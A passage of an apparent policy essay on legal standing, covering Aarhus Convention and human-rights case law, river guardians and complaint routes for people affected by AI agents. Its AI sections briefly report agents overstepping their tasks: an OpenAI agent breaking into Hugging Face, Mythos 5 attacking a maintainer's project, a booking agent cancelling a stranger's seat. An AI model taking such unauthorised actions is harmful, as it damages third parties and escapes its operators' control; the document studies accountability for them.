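The reform left out *state aid*, meaning money or other advantages that governments give to particular businesses. The Commission must approve most large grants of aid, and its decisions help determine which power stations get built. After the Commission approved British support for Hinkley Point C, two Austrian organisations, Ökobüro and GLOBAL 2000, complained that they had no way to challenge the approval.

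The Committee agreed with them in March 2021. The European Commission's *Proposal for a Council Decision* (2025) quotes the Committee's recommendation that "members of the public" should be able to challenge aid decisions that break EU environmental law. ClientEarth (2021) noted that the finding did not affect the money for Hinkley Point C because it did not apply to past decisions.

In May 2025, four years after the finding, the European Commission created a separate review procedure for state aid. According to the Commission's *State aid* (2025), the Committee concluded in August 2025 that the EU now complied, and the Meeting of the Parties agreed on 20 November 2025.

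Only environmental organisations can use the new procedure, and they have eight weeks to apply. They can challenge only decisions that follow a formal investigation. The Commission expects 12 to 18 such decisions a year and approves most aid without a formal investigation. The breach must also lie in the activity that receives the aid or in something "indissolubly linked" to the aid's purpose. In one case about wind farms, the EU courts held that the operating licences were not linked closely enough to the subsidy.

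Surprisingly, the Committee was satisfied, even though it had asked for members of the public to have access and a person living beside a subsidised power station still can't apply. The Committee may have thought that an organisation could bring the case for her, but she would have to find one that is willing.

### Would wider standing flood the courts?

The oldest argument for narrow standing is that courts would otherwise be overwhelmed with claims. The EU's reform offers a small test. Under the old rules, there were 48 requests for internal review in about 14 years, or between three and four a year. Under the new rules, the Commission logged 69 from December 2021 to July 2025, or about 19 a year. The rate rose more than fivefold, but 19 requests a year is not many for an institution with some 32,000 staff.

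The numbers are less reassuring than they look, because people may not bother with a procedure that has never changed a measure. A stronger remedy would probably attract more requests. Some of the new requests also overlap: the Commission's register lists ten consecutive ones about the same alleged failure over national energy plans, several from groups that oppose wind farms. The Commission prefers groups with the same complaint to send one joint request, which reduces duplication without excluding anyone.

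The Australian state of New South Wales has gone much further. Since 1980 it has let any person go to court over a breach of its main planning law. Critics predicted a rush of vexatious cases. Jerrold Cripps, a former chief judge of the court that hears cases under this law, later said this had not happened and the argument was wholly discredited. He was giving his impression rather than statistical evidence, but he was well placed to notice such a rush.

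The likely explanation is that standing is only one of the things that keep people out of court. Suing takes years, costs money and usually ends in defeat. The parts of Article 9 therefore conflict slightly, since making environmental cases cheap, as Article 9(4) requires, removes one reason not to bring a weak one.

Delay is a better argument for stricter standing rules than the number of claims, but stricter rules would do little to reduce it, because a large project nearly always has a neighbour who would pass even a strict test. One hopeless claim can hold up a railway or a wind farm for years. The UK Government said in January 2025 that more than half of its decisions on major infrastructure had been taken to court, and that each case took about a year and a half. Lord Banner, a barrister who reviewed these legal challenges for the government in 2024, found no case for changing the rules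 on standing and recommended faster procedures instead.

Narrow standing rules mostly stop cases in which the harm is spread thinly across many people or falls on a place where nobody lives. In those cases, a better claimant is unlikely to come forward.

### Would judges take over from politicians?

Antonin Scalia, who wrote the main opinion in *Lujan*, had made the political argument in a 1983 article, before he joined the Supreme Court. He thought courts exist to protect individuals and minorities from the majority. If a harm falls on nearly everyone, he argued, the majority can protect itself by voting, and judges who step in are making a decision that belongs to elected politicians.

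*Carvalho* gives this view some support. The families wanted judges to replace an emissions target that elected bodies had negotiated. They lost, but the political process eventually produced a target within the range they had asked for, when the EU raised it to at least 55% in 2021. However, the families from Kenya and Fiji had no vote in that process.

The argument is weaker when the law already exists. If parliament has limited groundwater pollution and an official ignores the limit, a judge who enforces it is carrying out the politicians' decision. Article 9(3) covers only challenges to breaches of existing law. In *Massachusetts v. EPA*, the judges likewise told the agency to base its answer on the statute Congress had passed, rather than writing an emissions standard themselves.

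Scalia's majority may also fail to protect itself. If a factory saves €10 million a year by polluting, and the pollution costs ten million people €3 each, the public loses three times what the factory gains. But the factory will hire lobbyists, and hardly anyone will change their vote over €3.

Courts can also hear a case without taking over the decision. When EU judges review a complex scientific assessment, they step in only if the institution made a "manifest error", and letting more people sue would not change that standard. Judges who worry about interfering in politics can be cautious about what they overturn instead of refusing to hear the case. The woman with the well might still lose, but she would find out whether the permit was lawful.

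## Organisations and guardians that act for others

The woman with the well can sue because the refinery threatens her well. If it threatened only the birds that nest in the estuary, a German court might find that no individual had a right at stake, even if the permit was unlawful. The Aarhus Convention relies on environmental organisations to bring cases like that.

The Aarhus Convention treats qualifying environmental organisations as if they had something to lose. Article 9(2) deems the interest they have under Article 2(5) sufficient to bring a case to court. In countries where claimants must show that a right has been impaired, it also deems these organisations to have rights that a decision could impair.

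The Aarhus Convention's preamble says the courts should be open to the public and its organisations so that the public's legitimate interests are protected and the law is enforced (FCDO, 2005). Enforcement better explains the special treatment of environmental organisations. An official who ignores a rule about nesting birds has little to fear if nobody can take the matter to court. In *Empowering Through Law*, Kingston, Alblas and colleagues (2023) call environmental organisations "regulatory intermediaries" and describe private enforcement as central to the EU's efforts to make its environmental laws work.

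Organisations also have the practical advantage of experience. A neighbour may challenge one permit in her life, while an organisation that challenges ten a year learns which arguments succeed and which consultants write careless assessments.

### How many members an organisation needs

States may set requirements for these organisations. In Sweden, an organisation could appeal against an environmental permit only if its statutes named the protection of nature and the environment as its purpose, it had been active there for at least three years, and it had at least 2,000 members.

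In 2006 a Swedish court allowed Stockholm to pump out the groundwater that would leak into a new tunnel for electric cables, and to put water back into the ground. A local association appealed, but the appeal court refused to hear the case because the association had fewer than 2,000 members. Sweden's Supreme Court then asked the EU's Court of Justice (CJEU) whether the membership rule was lawful.

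The Swedish government admitted that only two associations in the country had enough members to appeal, and suggested that local groups ask one of them to appeal on their behalf. In *Djurgården-Lilla Värtans Miljöskyddsförening v Stockholms kommun genom dess marknämnd* (2009), the CJEU found this inadequate because a large association might not care about a small local project. The two associations would also have to choose among many requests, using criteria that no court could review.

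Sweden also argued that local groups had plenty of chances to take part before the decision. The CJEU replied that those chances didn't replace being able to challenge the decision in court.

States may still require an organisation to have environmental protection as its purpose. They may also set a minimum membership to check that it exists and is active, but the minimum must not be so high that it defeats the aim of wide access to justice. Advocate General Sharpston, who advised the court, would have ruled out any minimum, according to InforMEA, a United Nations portal on environmental treaties. Membership size is a crude test, because a dozen ornithologists may know more about an estuary than 2,000 paying members. Sweden later cut its threshold to 100 members and let smaller groups show public support in other ways.

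### Rules that protect no one in particular

Germany took a different approach and restricted what organisations could argue. The company Trianel wanted to build a coal-fired power station in Lünen, within eight kilometres of five protected nature areas. The local branch of Friends of the Earth challenged the permit in court. The judges thought the permit was unlawful because the environmental assessment had not shown that the plant was unlikely to have a significant effect on those areas.

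They also thought they couldn't act on this. German law let a recognised organisation sue without showing that its own rights had been impaired, but the organisation could rely only on rules that gave rights to individuals. The rules on nature areas protected the general public, so the organisation couldn't use them.

The CJEU's *Bund für Umwelt und Naturschutz Deutschland, Landesverband Nordrhein-Westfalen eV v Bezirksregierung Arnsberg* (2011), known as *Trianel*, rejected that restriction. Most environmental law serves the public interest, so the German rule stopped organisations from checking compliance with most of it. The judges added that a country can't make an organisation meet conditions that only other claimants could meet, such as living near the plant or suffering its effects.

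Germany may still limit individuals to claims about their own rights, so an organisation can win a case about a rare frog when the people living beside its pond would lose the same case.

### From permits to snow machines and diesel cars

Both rulings concerned Article 9(2), on permits. Article 9(3), on other breaches of environmental law, doesn't mention organisations and leaves the criteria for who can sue to national law. In a 2011 case about protecting brown bears in Slovakia, the CJEU held that nobody could rely on Article 9(3) alone in court. But it told national judges to interpret their procedural rules in line with the article as far as possible, as *Balancing EU Autonomy and International Obligations* explains.

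In the next case, an Austrian ski resort wanted to extend its permit for a snow-making plant that took water from a river. An organisation called Protect objected that the plant was damaging the river and that its noise was driving away protected birds. The authority refused to let Protect take part because it had no rights under water law. Protect therefore could not sue either, since Austria allowed only those who had taken part as parties to do so.

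In *Protect Natur-, Arten- und Landschaftsschutz Umweltorganisation v Bezirkshauptmannschaft Gmünd* (2017), the CJEU read Article 9(3) of the Aarhus Convention together with Article 47 of the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights, which guarantees an effective remedy. It held that national criteria may not be so strict that environmental organisations effectively can't challenge breaches of EU environmental law. If a country lets only parties to an administrative procedure challenge the resulting decision in court, it must let such an organisation become a party.

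In 2022 the CJEU applied this reasoning to a product. Deutsche Umwelthilfe, a German organisation, wanted to challenge the approval of software in Volkswagen diesel cars. The software ran the cars' pollution controls at full strength only when the outside temperature was above 15°C, and the average temperature in Germany in 2018 was 10.4°C. German law let organisations challenge the approval of a "project", such as a power station, but not of a "product".

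The CJEU held that national criteria may determine who can sue, but may not bar challenges under whole categories of environmental law. It rejected the German vehicle authority's argument that the exclusion was needed to avoid an *actio popularis*, because an organisation that has met the national criteria for bringing environmental cases is sufficiently concerned by a breach. Nor did it accept the large number of product approvals as a reason for the exclusion, since each approval may cover many vehicles.

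It is disputed whether Article 9(3) supports this. Danthinne, Eliantonio and Peeters (2022), in *Justifying a presumed standing for environmental NGOs*, point out that the drafters gave organisations a presumption of standing only in Article 9(2) and deliberately left Article 9(3) vague. Some courts have nonetheless applied the presumption to Article 9(3) as well.

The text supports the sceptics, because the drafters could easily have written the presumption in both places if they had wanted it there. But a right to challenge breaches of environmental law is of little use if the most likely challengers can't use it. The CJEU avoided part of the problem by also relying on the Charter. That makes its conclusion easier to defend inside the EU, but it doesn't help an organisation in Georgia or Norway, where the Charter doesn't apply. In those countries, the safer claim is the weaker one from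 the Belgian case, that a country may not shut out almost all environmental organisations.

### The older women of Switzerland

Organisations can also act for people who are too numerous, or whose individual losses are too uncertain, to succeed alone. KlimaSeniorinnen is a Swiss association of more than 2,000 older women, who are at greater risk than most people during heatwaves. The association and four individual women argued that Switzerland was doing too little about climate change. After the Swiss courts declined to examine the merits, the association and the four women went to the European Court of Human Rights, which applies the European Convention on Human Rights rather than EU law.

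That treaty lets people complain only if they are victims of a violation. According to ESCR-Net's *Verein KlimaSeniorinnen Schweiz and Others v. Switzerland*, an individual who complains about climate change must show that she is exposed to its effects with high intensity and that she has a pressing need for individual protection because other measures to reduce the harm are missing or inadequate.

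In the European Court of Human Rights' *Case of Verein KlimaSeniorinnen Schweiz and Others v. Switzerland* (2024), the four women who applied as individuals failed. They belonged to a vulnerable group, and heatwaves had made their lives worse, but the judges were not persuaded that any of them had a critical medical condition that ordinary precautions could not relieve. The headnote describes the threshold for individuals as "especially high".

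The association succeeded, under a separate test with three conditions:

- It must be lawfully established in the country or have standing to act there.
- Its statutes must give it the purpose of defending the human rights of its members or other affected people, including against climate change.
- It must be genuinely qualified to represent people whose lives, health or wellbeing climate change threatens.

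The association did not have to show that any of its members would have qualified as a victim. The judges then found that Switzerland had violated the right to respect for private and family life, partly because the country had no adequate limit on its total future emissions.

The 2,000 women can bring a case as a group, although none of them can bring one alone. Cornerstone Barristers' *Pioneering Verdict* describes the difficulty as a "Catch-22", because climate change harms people collectively but it is hard for any one person to bring an arguable case. Lowering the threshold for everyone instead could have let almost anyone in Europe sue. The CJEU made the opposite choice about groups in *Carvalho*, where the Sami association failed along with the families.

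The ruling has limits. ClientEarth's *Victim or not* explains that the court based it partly on the women's lack of access to a court in Switzerland. In *Cannavacciuolo*, a 2025 case about toxic waste near Naples, the court that had ruled for the women refused to extend its generous treatment of associations beyond climate change. The reasoning about collective harm makes that refusal hard to justify, although people who live next to a dump can usually prove their own exposure more easily than people affected by climate change.

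### People who do not exist yet

Unlike the members of KlimaSeniorinnen, future generations can't join an organisation that acts for them. Article 1 of the Aarhus Convention aims to protect the right of "every person of present and future generations" to an adequate environment, but the Convention's definition of "the public" doesn't include people who haven't been born. They can't request documents or comment on a permit, and no article appoints anyone to do so for them. Organisations act for them informally. The European Environmental Bureau's *Challenge accepted* (2025), for example, begins its case for access to justice with the aim in Article 1.

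Some countries have gone further by letting people or officials act for future generations. In *Oposa v. Factoran* (1993), the Philippine Supreme Court let a group of children challenge logging licences on behalf of their own generation and later ones. Wales has had a Future Generations Commissioner since 2016. Welsh ministers appoint the commissioner, who can review how public bodies take account of the long term and can make recommendations to them. A body that doesn't follow a recommendation must explain why. The commissioner can't block a decision, so these powers are closer to the Convention's duty to take "due account" than to a right to sue.

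### Guardians for rivers

In *Should Trees Have Standing?* (1972), the American law professor Christopher Stone went further and proposed that nature have legal standing of its own. Suppose a factory pollutes a stream and harms a farmer downstream. Stone pointed out that without such standing, the law overlooks the stream in three ways. The case goes to court only if the farmer chooses to sue, and he may not want to risk his job at the factory. If he does sue, the court counts his losses but not those of the fish. If he wins, the money goes to him, and he doesn't have to spend it on cleaning the stream.

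Stone proposed that a court appoint a guardian for the stream, as courts already do for people who can't manage their own affairs. The guardian could sue in the stream's name, ask the court to count the damage to the stream, and spend any compensation on restoring it. Stone noted that companies and ships can't speak either, but lawyers routinely represent them in court.

One objection is that nobody knows what a stream needs. Stone answered that he could tell when his lawn needed water more easily than a government lawyer could tell whether the United States "wanted" to appeal a case. His answer works quite well for a lawn, which plainly does worse without water, but less well when different parts of an ecosystem have different needs. New Zealand kills stoats and possums to save its native birds, and a guardian of the forest would probably disagree with a guardian of the possums about whether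 it should.

New Zealand also has the best-known working model of guardianship. A 2017 law made the Whanganui River a legal person named Te Awa Tupua. The law settled claims that Māori had pursued since the nineteenth century, so it rests on their relationship with the river as well as arguments like Stone's.

Two people, known together as Te Pou Tupua, speak for the river. The Māori tribes with interests in the river nominate one, the government nominates the other, and the nominators appoint both jointly. The first two were Turama Hawira and Tariana Turia, a former government minister. They must act in the river's interests, not those of whoever nominated them. The law gives them an advisory group and sets values they must follow, including treating the river as a single living whole from the mountains to the sea.

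The river's new status didn't cancel existing rights, so a hydroelectric scheme still diverts water from the headwaters. The guardians have no general veto over what public bodies allow, but officials who make certain decisions about the river must take its status and values into account. The guardians' main advantage over an ordinary environmental group is that it is publicly known who they are and how they were appointed.

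### Which bodies could speak for non-users

Non-users of AI are often in a similar position to the Swiss women. Nobody will start a court case over a 30-second message about restaurants, even if strangers lose 83,000 hours in total, so any complaint will have to come from an organisation.

Several existing kinds of organisation could act for affected people. A passengers' association could act for Ben, a patients' organisation for the woman whose clinic stopped sending her reminders, and a foundation that supports free software for Oskar. EU law already lets approved consumer organisations bring some collective actions over breaches of the AI Act. How a regulator should decide which bodies qualify is a harder question, and the environmental cases suggest some answers.

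| Question | Environmental and climate cases | A body that speaks for non-users |
|---|---|---|
| What is it for? | A state may require environmental protection as its purpose | Its statutes could name the people it serves, such as passengers or patients |
| Is it real? | A state may check that it is active, but not by demanding 2,000 members | Past complaints or research should be enough, because non-users seldom know they have anything to join |
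| Must it suffer harm itself? | No | No |
| Does it know the people it speaks for? | In Strasbourg, an association must be genuinely qualified and representative | It should show how it finds out what they need |

The Swedish case illustrates the risk of recognising too few bodies. If only two organisations in a country could complain about AI agents, they would receive more requests than they could handle and would probably pick the cases that attracted publicity, which might not include Oskar's library.

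The ruling on diesel software may be even more useful, because a developer releases one model and its agents then take millions of actions for different users. Challenging those actions one at a time would be like challenging each Volkswagen on the road. A body that could challenge the release, or the rules the agents follow, would deal with the cause. The cases show why it makes little sense to allow challenges to a single power station but not to a product that millions of people use, though they don't establish a right to bring such challenges against AI.

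None of these cases settles the problem of funding. AI companies can afford to fund a friendly organisation that never objects to anything important. A regulator could require each organisation to publish its funding, and recognise several organisations for the same group so that no single one can concede the group's interests.

### How AI developers treat animals

Animals can't join an organisation or file a complaint, but AI systems affect them too. Suppose Anna asks her agent to get rid of mice in the office as cheaply as possible. It may order glue traps, which can leave a mouse struggling for hours. A rule about human non-users wouldn't cover the mice.

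Environmental law protects animals mostly as species or as parts of a habitat, but groups that care about individual animals can sometimes use it. In the CJEU's *Stichting Varkens in Nood and Others* (2021), the case about housing for 855 sows, the first-named challenger was a foundation whose name means "pigs in need". However, a permit that complies with every rule on ammonia can still allow conditions in which the sows suffer.

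Some rules for AI mention animals or other non-human beings. Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models lists the welfare of non-human beings whose interests matter morally among many considerations for the model to weigh, but doesn't specify how much weight it should get. The EU's 2025 code of practice for developers of general-purpose models includes non-human welfare among the matters to consider when looking for serious risks. Neither document appoints anyone to represent non-human beings.

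*What do Large Language Models Say About Animals?* (Kanepajs, Basu and colleagues, 2025) introduced AnimalHarmBench, a benchmark of 1,850 questions from Reddit and 2,500 synthetic questions that combined 50 kinds of animal with 50 scenarios. Language models answered the questions, and other models judged whether each answer was likely to increase or decrease harm to animals. The results differed significantly between models and between kinds of animal.

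*Speciesism in AI* (Jotautaitė, Caviola and colleagues, 2025) found that models reliably recognised statements that discriminate against animals because of their species, but rarely condemned them. In free writing, the models often justified harming farmed animals but refused to do so for other animals. Most of the people who wrote the training data eat pigs and keep dogs as pets, and the models seem to have learned their attitudes.

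Both studies tested models that are now more than a year old, and they measured what models write rather than what agents do. A model could condemn glue traps in an essay and still buy them for Anna. The benchmarks also inevitably reflect a moral position, because somebody has to decide what counts as harm to a mouse and whether a model *should* condemn the way most people treat pigs.

### Agents as representatives

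If an organisation can speak for absent people, perhaps an AI agent can too. *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents* (Anthis, Burke and colleagues, 2026) tests this in a series of experiments. The researchers, from the University of Chicago and Google DeepMind, built "pluralistic agents", each of which interviews one person and then argues on that person's behalf in a discussion with other agents. Another agent writes up the group's policy.

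The researchers began with simulated people. In 1,000 discussions about how to govern swarms of AI agents, the representatives agreed so readily that every discussion ended at the earliest possible round. The researchers therefore changed the task to dividing a budget between four priorities, where more for one means less for another.

They measured each simulated person's influence by how close the group's budget came to the one that person wanted. The score is 100 minus half the sum of the differences. For example, if someone wants to split the money 40, 30, 20 and 10, and the group settles on 25 for each priority, the differences are 15, 5, 5 and 15. Half their sum is 20, so the score is 80.

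In 5,947 of these discussions, the researchers randomly varied the agents' instructions, speaking order and models. People got more of what they wanted if they told their agent to write longer messages, be less cooperative or state their preferences in numbers. Honest numbers helped more than exaggerated ones. Agents that spoke later or ran on Claude Opus 5 had more influence, and those that ran on Mistral Large had the least. Telling an agent to be more analytical made no significant difference.

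Then 746 Americans tried three processes in random order. In one, they themselves joined a discussion with four AI agents. In another, an agent represented them. In the third, an AI system interviewed them and wrote the policy alone.

| Process | Average satisfaction out of 10 |
|---|---|
| Taking part directly | 7.6 |
| Represented by an agent | 6.9 |
| A single AI system | 6.1 |

Anthis and colleagues report that representation by an agent closed 68% of the satisfaction gap between the single system and direct participation, and 82% of the gap in perceived fairness. The 68% comes from a separate questionnaire. On the ratings in the table, the agents closed only a little over half the satisfaction gap. Participants mostly agreed that their agent had represented them accurately, but one complained that their agent "was steamrolled". 80% were moderately or extremely worried that people could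 manipulate the system.

The results are encouraging for people who can be interviewed. They are much weaker evidence about absent groups, because every participant was there to tell the agent what to say and to judge the result. The other people in each discussion were simulated, and the researchers didn't intend those simulations to predict how real people would behave. The experiment also measured whether participants liked the process, not whether it produced better policies.

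Simulating a group without asking its members is riskier. Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson (2025) compared four models with 3,200 human participants across 16 demographic identities. The models tended to describe a group as outsiders see it and to make its members sound too similar. Newer models may do better, but a patient who disagrees with most other patients would still be easy to miss.

A simulated patient could still help Priya's agent notice problems. If the agent asked it who might depend on two-digit years, the simulated patient might mention dates of birth, and the agent could then look for medical software. But a simulated patient can't consent on behalf of real patients, and its silence doesn't prove that they have no objection. The agent has no reason to simulate Ben, since it can email him.

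A company that runs an agent has a conflict of interest if it also writes the instructions for the simulated objectors. The experiment found that a more cooperative representative gets less, so the company could weaken the opposition by telling the objectors to be polite. The Lithuanian developer's consultant had a similar conflict when it evaluated the public's comments on its own client's project. An outside organisation should write the instructions and be able to read the discussion.

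### Nobody elected them

Critics complain that environmental organisations, river guardians and patients' groups claim to speak for others who never chose them. Birds in an estuary, for example, can't remove the head of a bird charity who misjudges what they want, as voters can with a minister. An organisation may also care more about its donors than about the people it describes, and donors tend to prefer funding work that helps otters over work that helps tannery workers.

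An organisation needs very little mandate of its own if it only asks a court to enforce rules made by elected politicians. When Friends of the Earth challenged the coal plant, it asked whether the permit complied with the law on nature areas. Judges decided that question, and the answer didn't depend on how many people supported Friends of the Earth.

An organisation needs more authority to act for others when it negotiates. Suppose a passengers' association agrees that a travel company may cancel passengers' seats as long as it pays €50 each time. Ben, one of those passengers, might have refused €500. The association has given up something that belonged to him, so he should be able to reject the deal and complain himself. Members of the public can do this if they hear about the agreement. Rivers and future people can't, which is a good reason to require a court or regulator's approval for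 any settlement made in their name.

The political theorist Jennifer Rubenstein argued in a 2014 article that we should ask whether organisations such as Oxfam misuse their power, instead of judging them as bad representatives. In her view, it is beside the point that nobody elected Oxfam. Her approach fits organisations that mostly provide aid or bring evidence. It fits less well when an organisation's influence comes from its claim to know what other people want, because the accuracy of that claim then matters a great deal.

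Even sincere representatives sometimes get things wrong. An organisation that opposes a wind farm to protect birds may poorly represent people who will live in a hotter climate, and one that supports it may do the same to the birds. The usual remedy is to hear both organisations and ask each for evidence, which is easier if the law doesn't give only one body the right to speak. Even the Whanganui River has two people to speak for it, each nominated by a different party.

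The objection also applies to the alternatives. Anna didn't represent Ben when she asked for a cheaper trip, and nobody elected the company that decided which bookings its agent could cancel. If no organisation may speak for the people an agent affects, the agent's builders and users will decide how much those people's interests count, and they have more reason than an organisation would to get it wrong.

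## How non-users can challenge what an AI system does

A passengers' association may be willing to complain on Ben's behalf, but someone with the power to put things right has to receive the complaint. The association also has to decide whether to object to the loss of one seat or to the travel company's decision to let its agent cancel other people's seats at all.

The Aarhus Convention distinguishes between a challenge to a refinery's permit, which a neighbour brings under Article 9(2), and a challenge to its excess emissions, which the neighbour brings under Article 9(3). An overseer's decision to release, permit or configure an AI system is more like the permit, and an AI agent's action is more like the excess emissions.

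| | One action by an agent | An overseer's decision |
|---|---|---|
| Example | The agent cancels Ben's seat | A developer releases a coding agent that can publish code without the maintainer's approval |
| Who has reason to complain | Ben | People the system is likely to harm, and organisations that act for them |
| Who could answer | The travel company | The developer, or a regulator that approved the release |
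| What would help | The seat back, or money | A delay, a new limit on the agent, or withdrawal |

Getting Ben his seat back would not change the company's rule, which would still apply to the next passenger. Challenging the rule could take a year, which would be too late for Ben's flight on Tuesday.

### What public documents say about complaints

Only one of the 63 documents in the audit by Shi and DiFranzo clearly showed a way to challenge an agent's action. A document had to describe a way to get a review or a remedy, so a feedback form was not enough. Another 28 documents described part of such a process, 31 were unclear, and three clearly showed there was none.

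The audit covers only public documents, so it can't show how many companies handle complaints well. None of the 46 research papers clearly showed a way to challenge an action, but researchers who build a coding agent have little reason to describe a complaints process. Shi and DiFranzo propose a better test, which is to study what happens when affected people complain and whether they get a correction.

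A complaint can fail even if a company has all the right departments. The travel company may log every cancellation and employ people to answer complaints, but if Ben can't tell them which cancellation he means, and they can't search the log by his name, the log doesn't help him.

### Finding out whose agent it was

Ben can probably work out which company cancelled his seat, but a stranger who gets an unwanted message may see only an email address. The law of agency encourages human agents to disclose whom they represent, so that liability falls on the right person in a dispute. Riedl and Desai want developers of shopping agents to adopt the same practice.

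Some AI agents won't disclose who operates them. *Who Owns This Agent?* (Chocron, Gressel and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to trace them. Tracing is difficult because the victim sees what the agent did, but not the account behind it. The company that hosts the agent's language model keeps logs for each account, but can't tell which of its many sessions caused the harm.

In 2026, an OpenAI agent broke into Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models. Hugging Face detected and contained the attack, while OpenAI separately noticed unusual activity in one of its evaluations. The attack was traced to OpenAI only after the two investigations were connected.

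The proposed method has four steps:

1. The victim reports the agent to an authorised body, such as the police or a platform's abuse team.
2. That body puts a distinctive piece of text where the agent will read it, for example an invented reference code in a reply to its email.
3. It asks the companies that host models to search their logs for the code, within a short period around the time the agent read it.
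4. The company that finds the code identifies the account. It can then warn or suspend the owner, or hand over details through the proper legal process.

In tests on synthetic conversations, the search found every code the researchers had planted. Exact codes can disappear if an agent's software summarises what it reads, so Chocron and colleagues also tried signals based on meaning, such as a particular combination of moods and topics. At the settings they chose, this method found 96.4% of the marked conversations and wrongly matched 1.5% of the unmarked ones. If a company had 20,000 unrelated conversations running at the time, about 300 would match. Such a match justifies a closer look, but suspending someone's account because of it would be unfair.

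The method doesn't reach people who run a model on their own computers. It also works only while the agent is still reading. If the agent cancelled Ben's seat on Sunday and then stopped, a new code would arrive too late. His booking reference might work instead, because the agent has already read it and the search can use any text that is long and unusual enough.

### Complaints under the AI Act

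Once Ben knows who is responsible, he needs a right he can use. In *Between Niti and Nyaya*, Gaikwad, Aragula and colleagues (2026) distinguish a duty that binds an organisation from a right that an affected person can invoke. North Carolina, for example, directs its agencies to notify people their AI systems may affect, but states in the same document that it creates no enforceable right. Gaikwad and colleagues suggest asking, for any rule, where a person can complain and who has the authority to correct the problem.

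The EU's AI Act provides better for complaints than for correction. Under Article 85, reproduced in Eduverse's *Remedies and penalties*, "any natural or legal person" with grounds to think that someone has broken the Act may complain to a market surveillance authority, the public body that enforces the Act's rules on AI systems. The complainant needs no particular interest in the matter, according to *EU AI Act Decoded*, a note by the law firm Steptoe. Ben could therefore complain, and so could his daughter or someone the booking agent hasn't affected. This is much broader than the Convention's rule on who may challenge a permit.

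However, the complaint has to be about a breach of the Act. Cancelling Ben's seat probably isn't one, since the Act imposes few duties on booking agents. Even when a complaint is valid, Article 85 only requires the authority to take it into account in its enforcement work, and doesn't entitle the complainant to a decision or a remedy. Under EU data protection law, by contrast, a complainant can go to court if the data protection authority doesn't tell him about the progress or outcome of his case within three months.

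Ben also has to find the right authority. According to PPC Land's *EU AI Office opens three complaint routes covering Google and Meta systems*, the European Commission's AI Office supervises most systems whose maker also built the underlying model, as well as AI inside very large platforms and search engines. National authorities handle most of the rest. Ben is unlikely to know who built the model inside a travel company's agent. The Commission's *AI Act complaints tool* makes this a little easier, because the AI Office may refer his complaint to a national authority if he agrees. He must give his name and contact details.

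The tool doesn't accept complaints about Articles 53 to 55, which set out the duties of companies that develop general-purpose models. For the most advanced models, those duties include assessing and reducing serious risks. The European Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026) accepts such complaints, but only from companies that build AI systems on someone else's model.

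This restriction is odd. If a developer fails to test whether its model attacks strangers, a start-up that builds a product on the model can formally complain. Oskar, whose library the model might attack, can't unless he also builds such a product. He can write to the AI Office, but he has no special right to do so.

### Explanations and collective actions

Article 86 of the AI Act gives some people a right to an explanation. According to the text on the European Commission's *Article 86* page, a person qualifies if all of these are true:

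- A deployer made a decision about her based on the output of a high-risk system listed in Annex III, other than one used in critical infrastructure.
- The decision has legal effects or affects her in a similarly significant way.
- She considers that it harms her health, safety or fundamental rights.

Hana, whose housing benefit the council stopped, would qualify if the council based its decision on such a system. The council would have to explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision. Her landlord loses rent but probably isn't "subject to" the decision, so he would get no explanation. AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme, notes that Article 86 matters only where data protection law doesn't already provide a right to an explanation. Article 86 may also have little effect before December 2027, when the main rules for Annex III systems start to apply.

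An explanation may show Hana that the system used the wrong income, but she still has to appeal under ordinary social security law to get her benefit back.

Data protection law may give Ben a better argument than the AI Act does. It restricts decisions that software makes alone if they significantly affect a person. He could argue that the agent made such a decision when it chose his seat. The travel company would probably reply that Anna asked for the savings and that losing one seat isn't significant enough, and it is unclear who would win.

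Approved consumer organisations can bring collective actions over breaches of the AI Act that harm consumers. They can ask a court to stop the breach and, in some cases, to order compensation. But a consumer is someone acting outside their trade or profession, so Ben probably doesn't count, because he is travelling for work. He would count if he had booked a holiday. The clinic that used Oskar's library doesn't count either, though its patients might.

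### The Council of Europe's convention

In 2024 the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, adopted a Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence, which countries outside Europe may also join. Article 14 requires states to provide accessible and effective remedies when AI systems lead to human rights violations, to the extent that their other international obligations already require remedies. States must also let the people concerned complain to a competent authority.

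Article 14 goes further than the AI Act in one respect. It requires that affected people receive enough information to contest a decision that AI made or substantially influenced and, where appropriate, the use of the system itself. Hana might be able to argue both that the system got her income wrong and that the council shouldn't use such a system for housing benefit at all.

Ben probably falls outside the convention, because losing a seat on a plane is seldom a violation of human rights. So do people harmed by national security activities, because states may exempt those activities. Each state can apply the convention's obligations to private companies directly or take other suitable measures, so a person harmed by a company may have weaker protection in one country than in another. The convention also has no equivalent of the Aarhus Compliance Committee to hear complaints from members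 of the public.

### Bills in the US Congress

Several American proposals would make it easier to sue after an AI system causes harm. The most relevant to non-users is the SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft by Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy. It would make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026).

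That description fits the maintainer whose project Mythos 5 attacked during a security exercise, since nobody had asked for the attack. But the attack failed, so there might be little to compensate. Whether it fits Ben depends on whose intentions matter. If Anna asked only for savings, she didn't intend him to lose his seat. If she told the agent to cancel his seat, she intended the cancellation, and the draft's rule probably wouldn't help him.

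Other proposals would help people harmed by AI sue. Representative Lori Trahan's CLAIM Act would make it easier for third parties to sue developers (Wu, 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*). The AI LEAD Act, a 2025 Senate bill, would apply product liability law to AI systems. Both private parties and attorneys general could sue over defective design or a failure to warn, according to a summary from the Senate Judiciary Committee.

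The Future of Life Institute (2026), a campaign group, has written a model bill for Congress. It would allow class actions and give people six years to sue from the day they discovered the injury. Starting the clock at discovery would help the woman whose clinic stopped sending reminders, since she may not find out for years.

All of these are about paying for harm that has already happened. Three bills also deal with the release of powerful models. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before release. The SAFE AI Act would let the Commerce Secretary block a release that seemed unacceptably dangerous, and Trahan's FRONTIER Act would also let the government block dangerous models. As Hashim and colleagues describe them, none of the bills gives non-users standing to challenge a release decision.

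General administrative law might fill part of this gap. In the United States, a person harmed by a federal agency's final decision can usually ask a court to review it. The MONITOR Act would produce such a decision each time the government approved a model. But an agency with the power to block releases may do nothing, and in *Heckler v. Chaney* (1985), the Supreme Court held that courts should normally presume they can't review an agency's choice not to take enforcement action.

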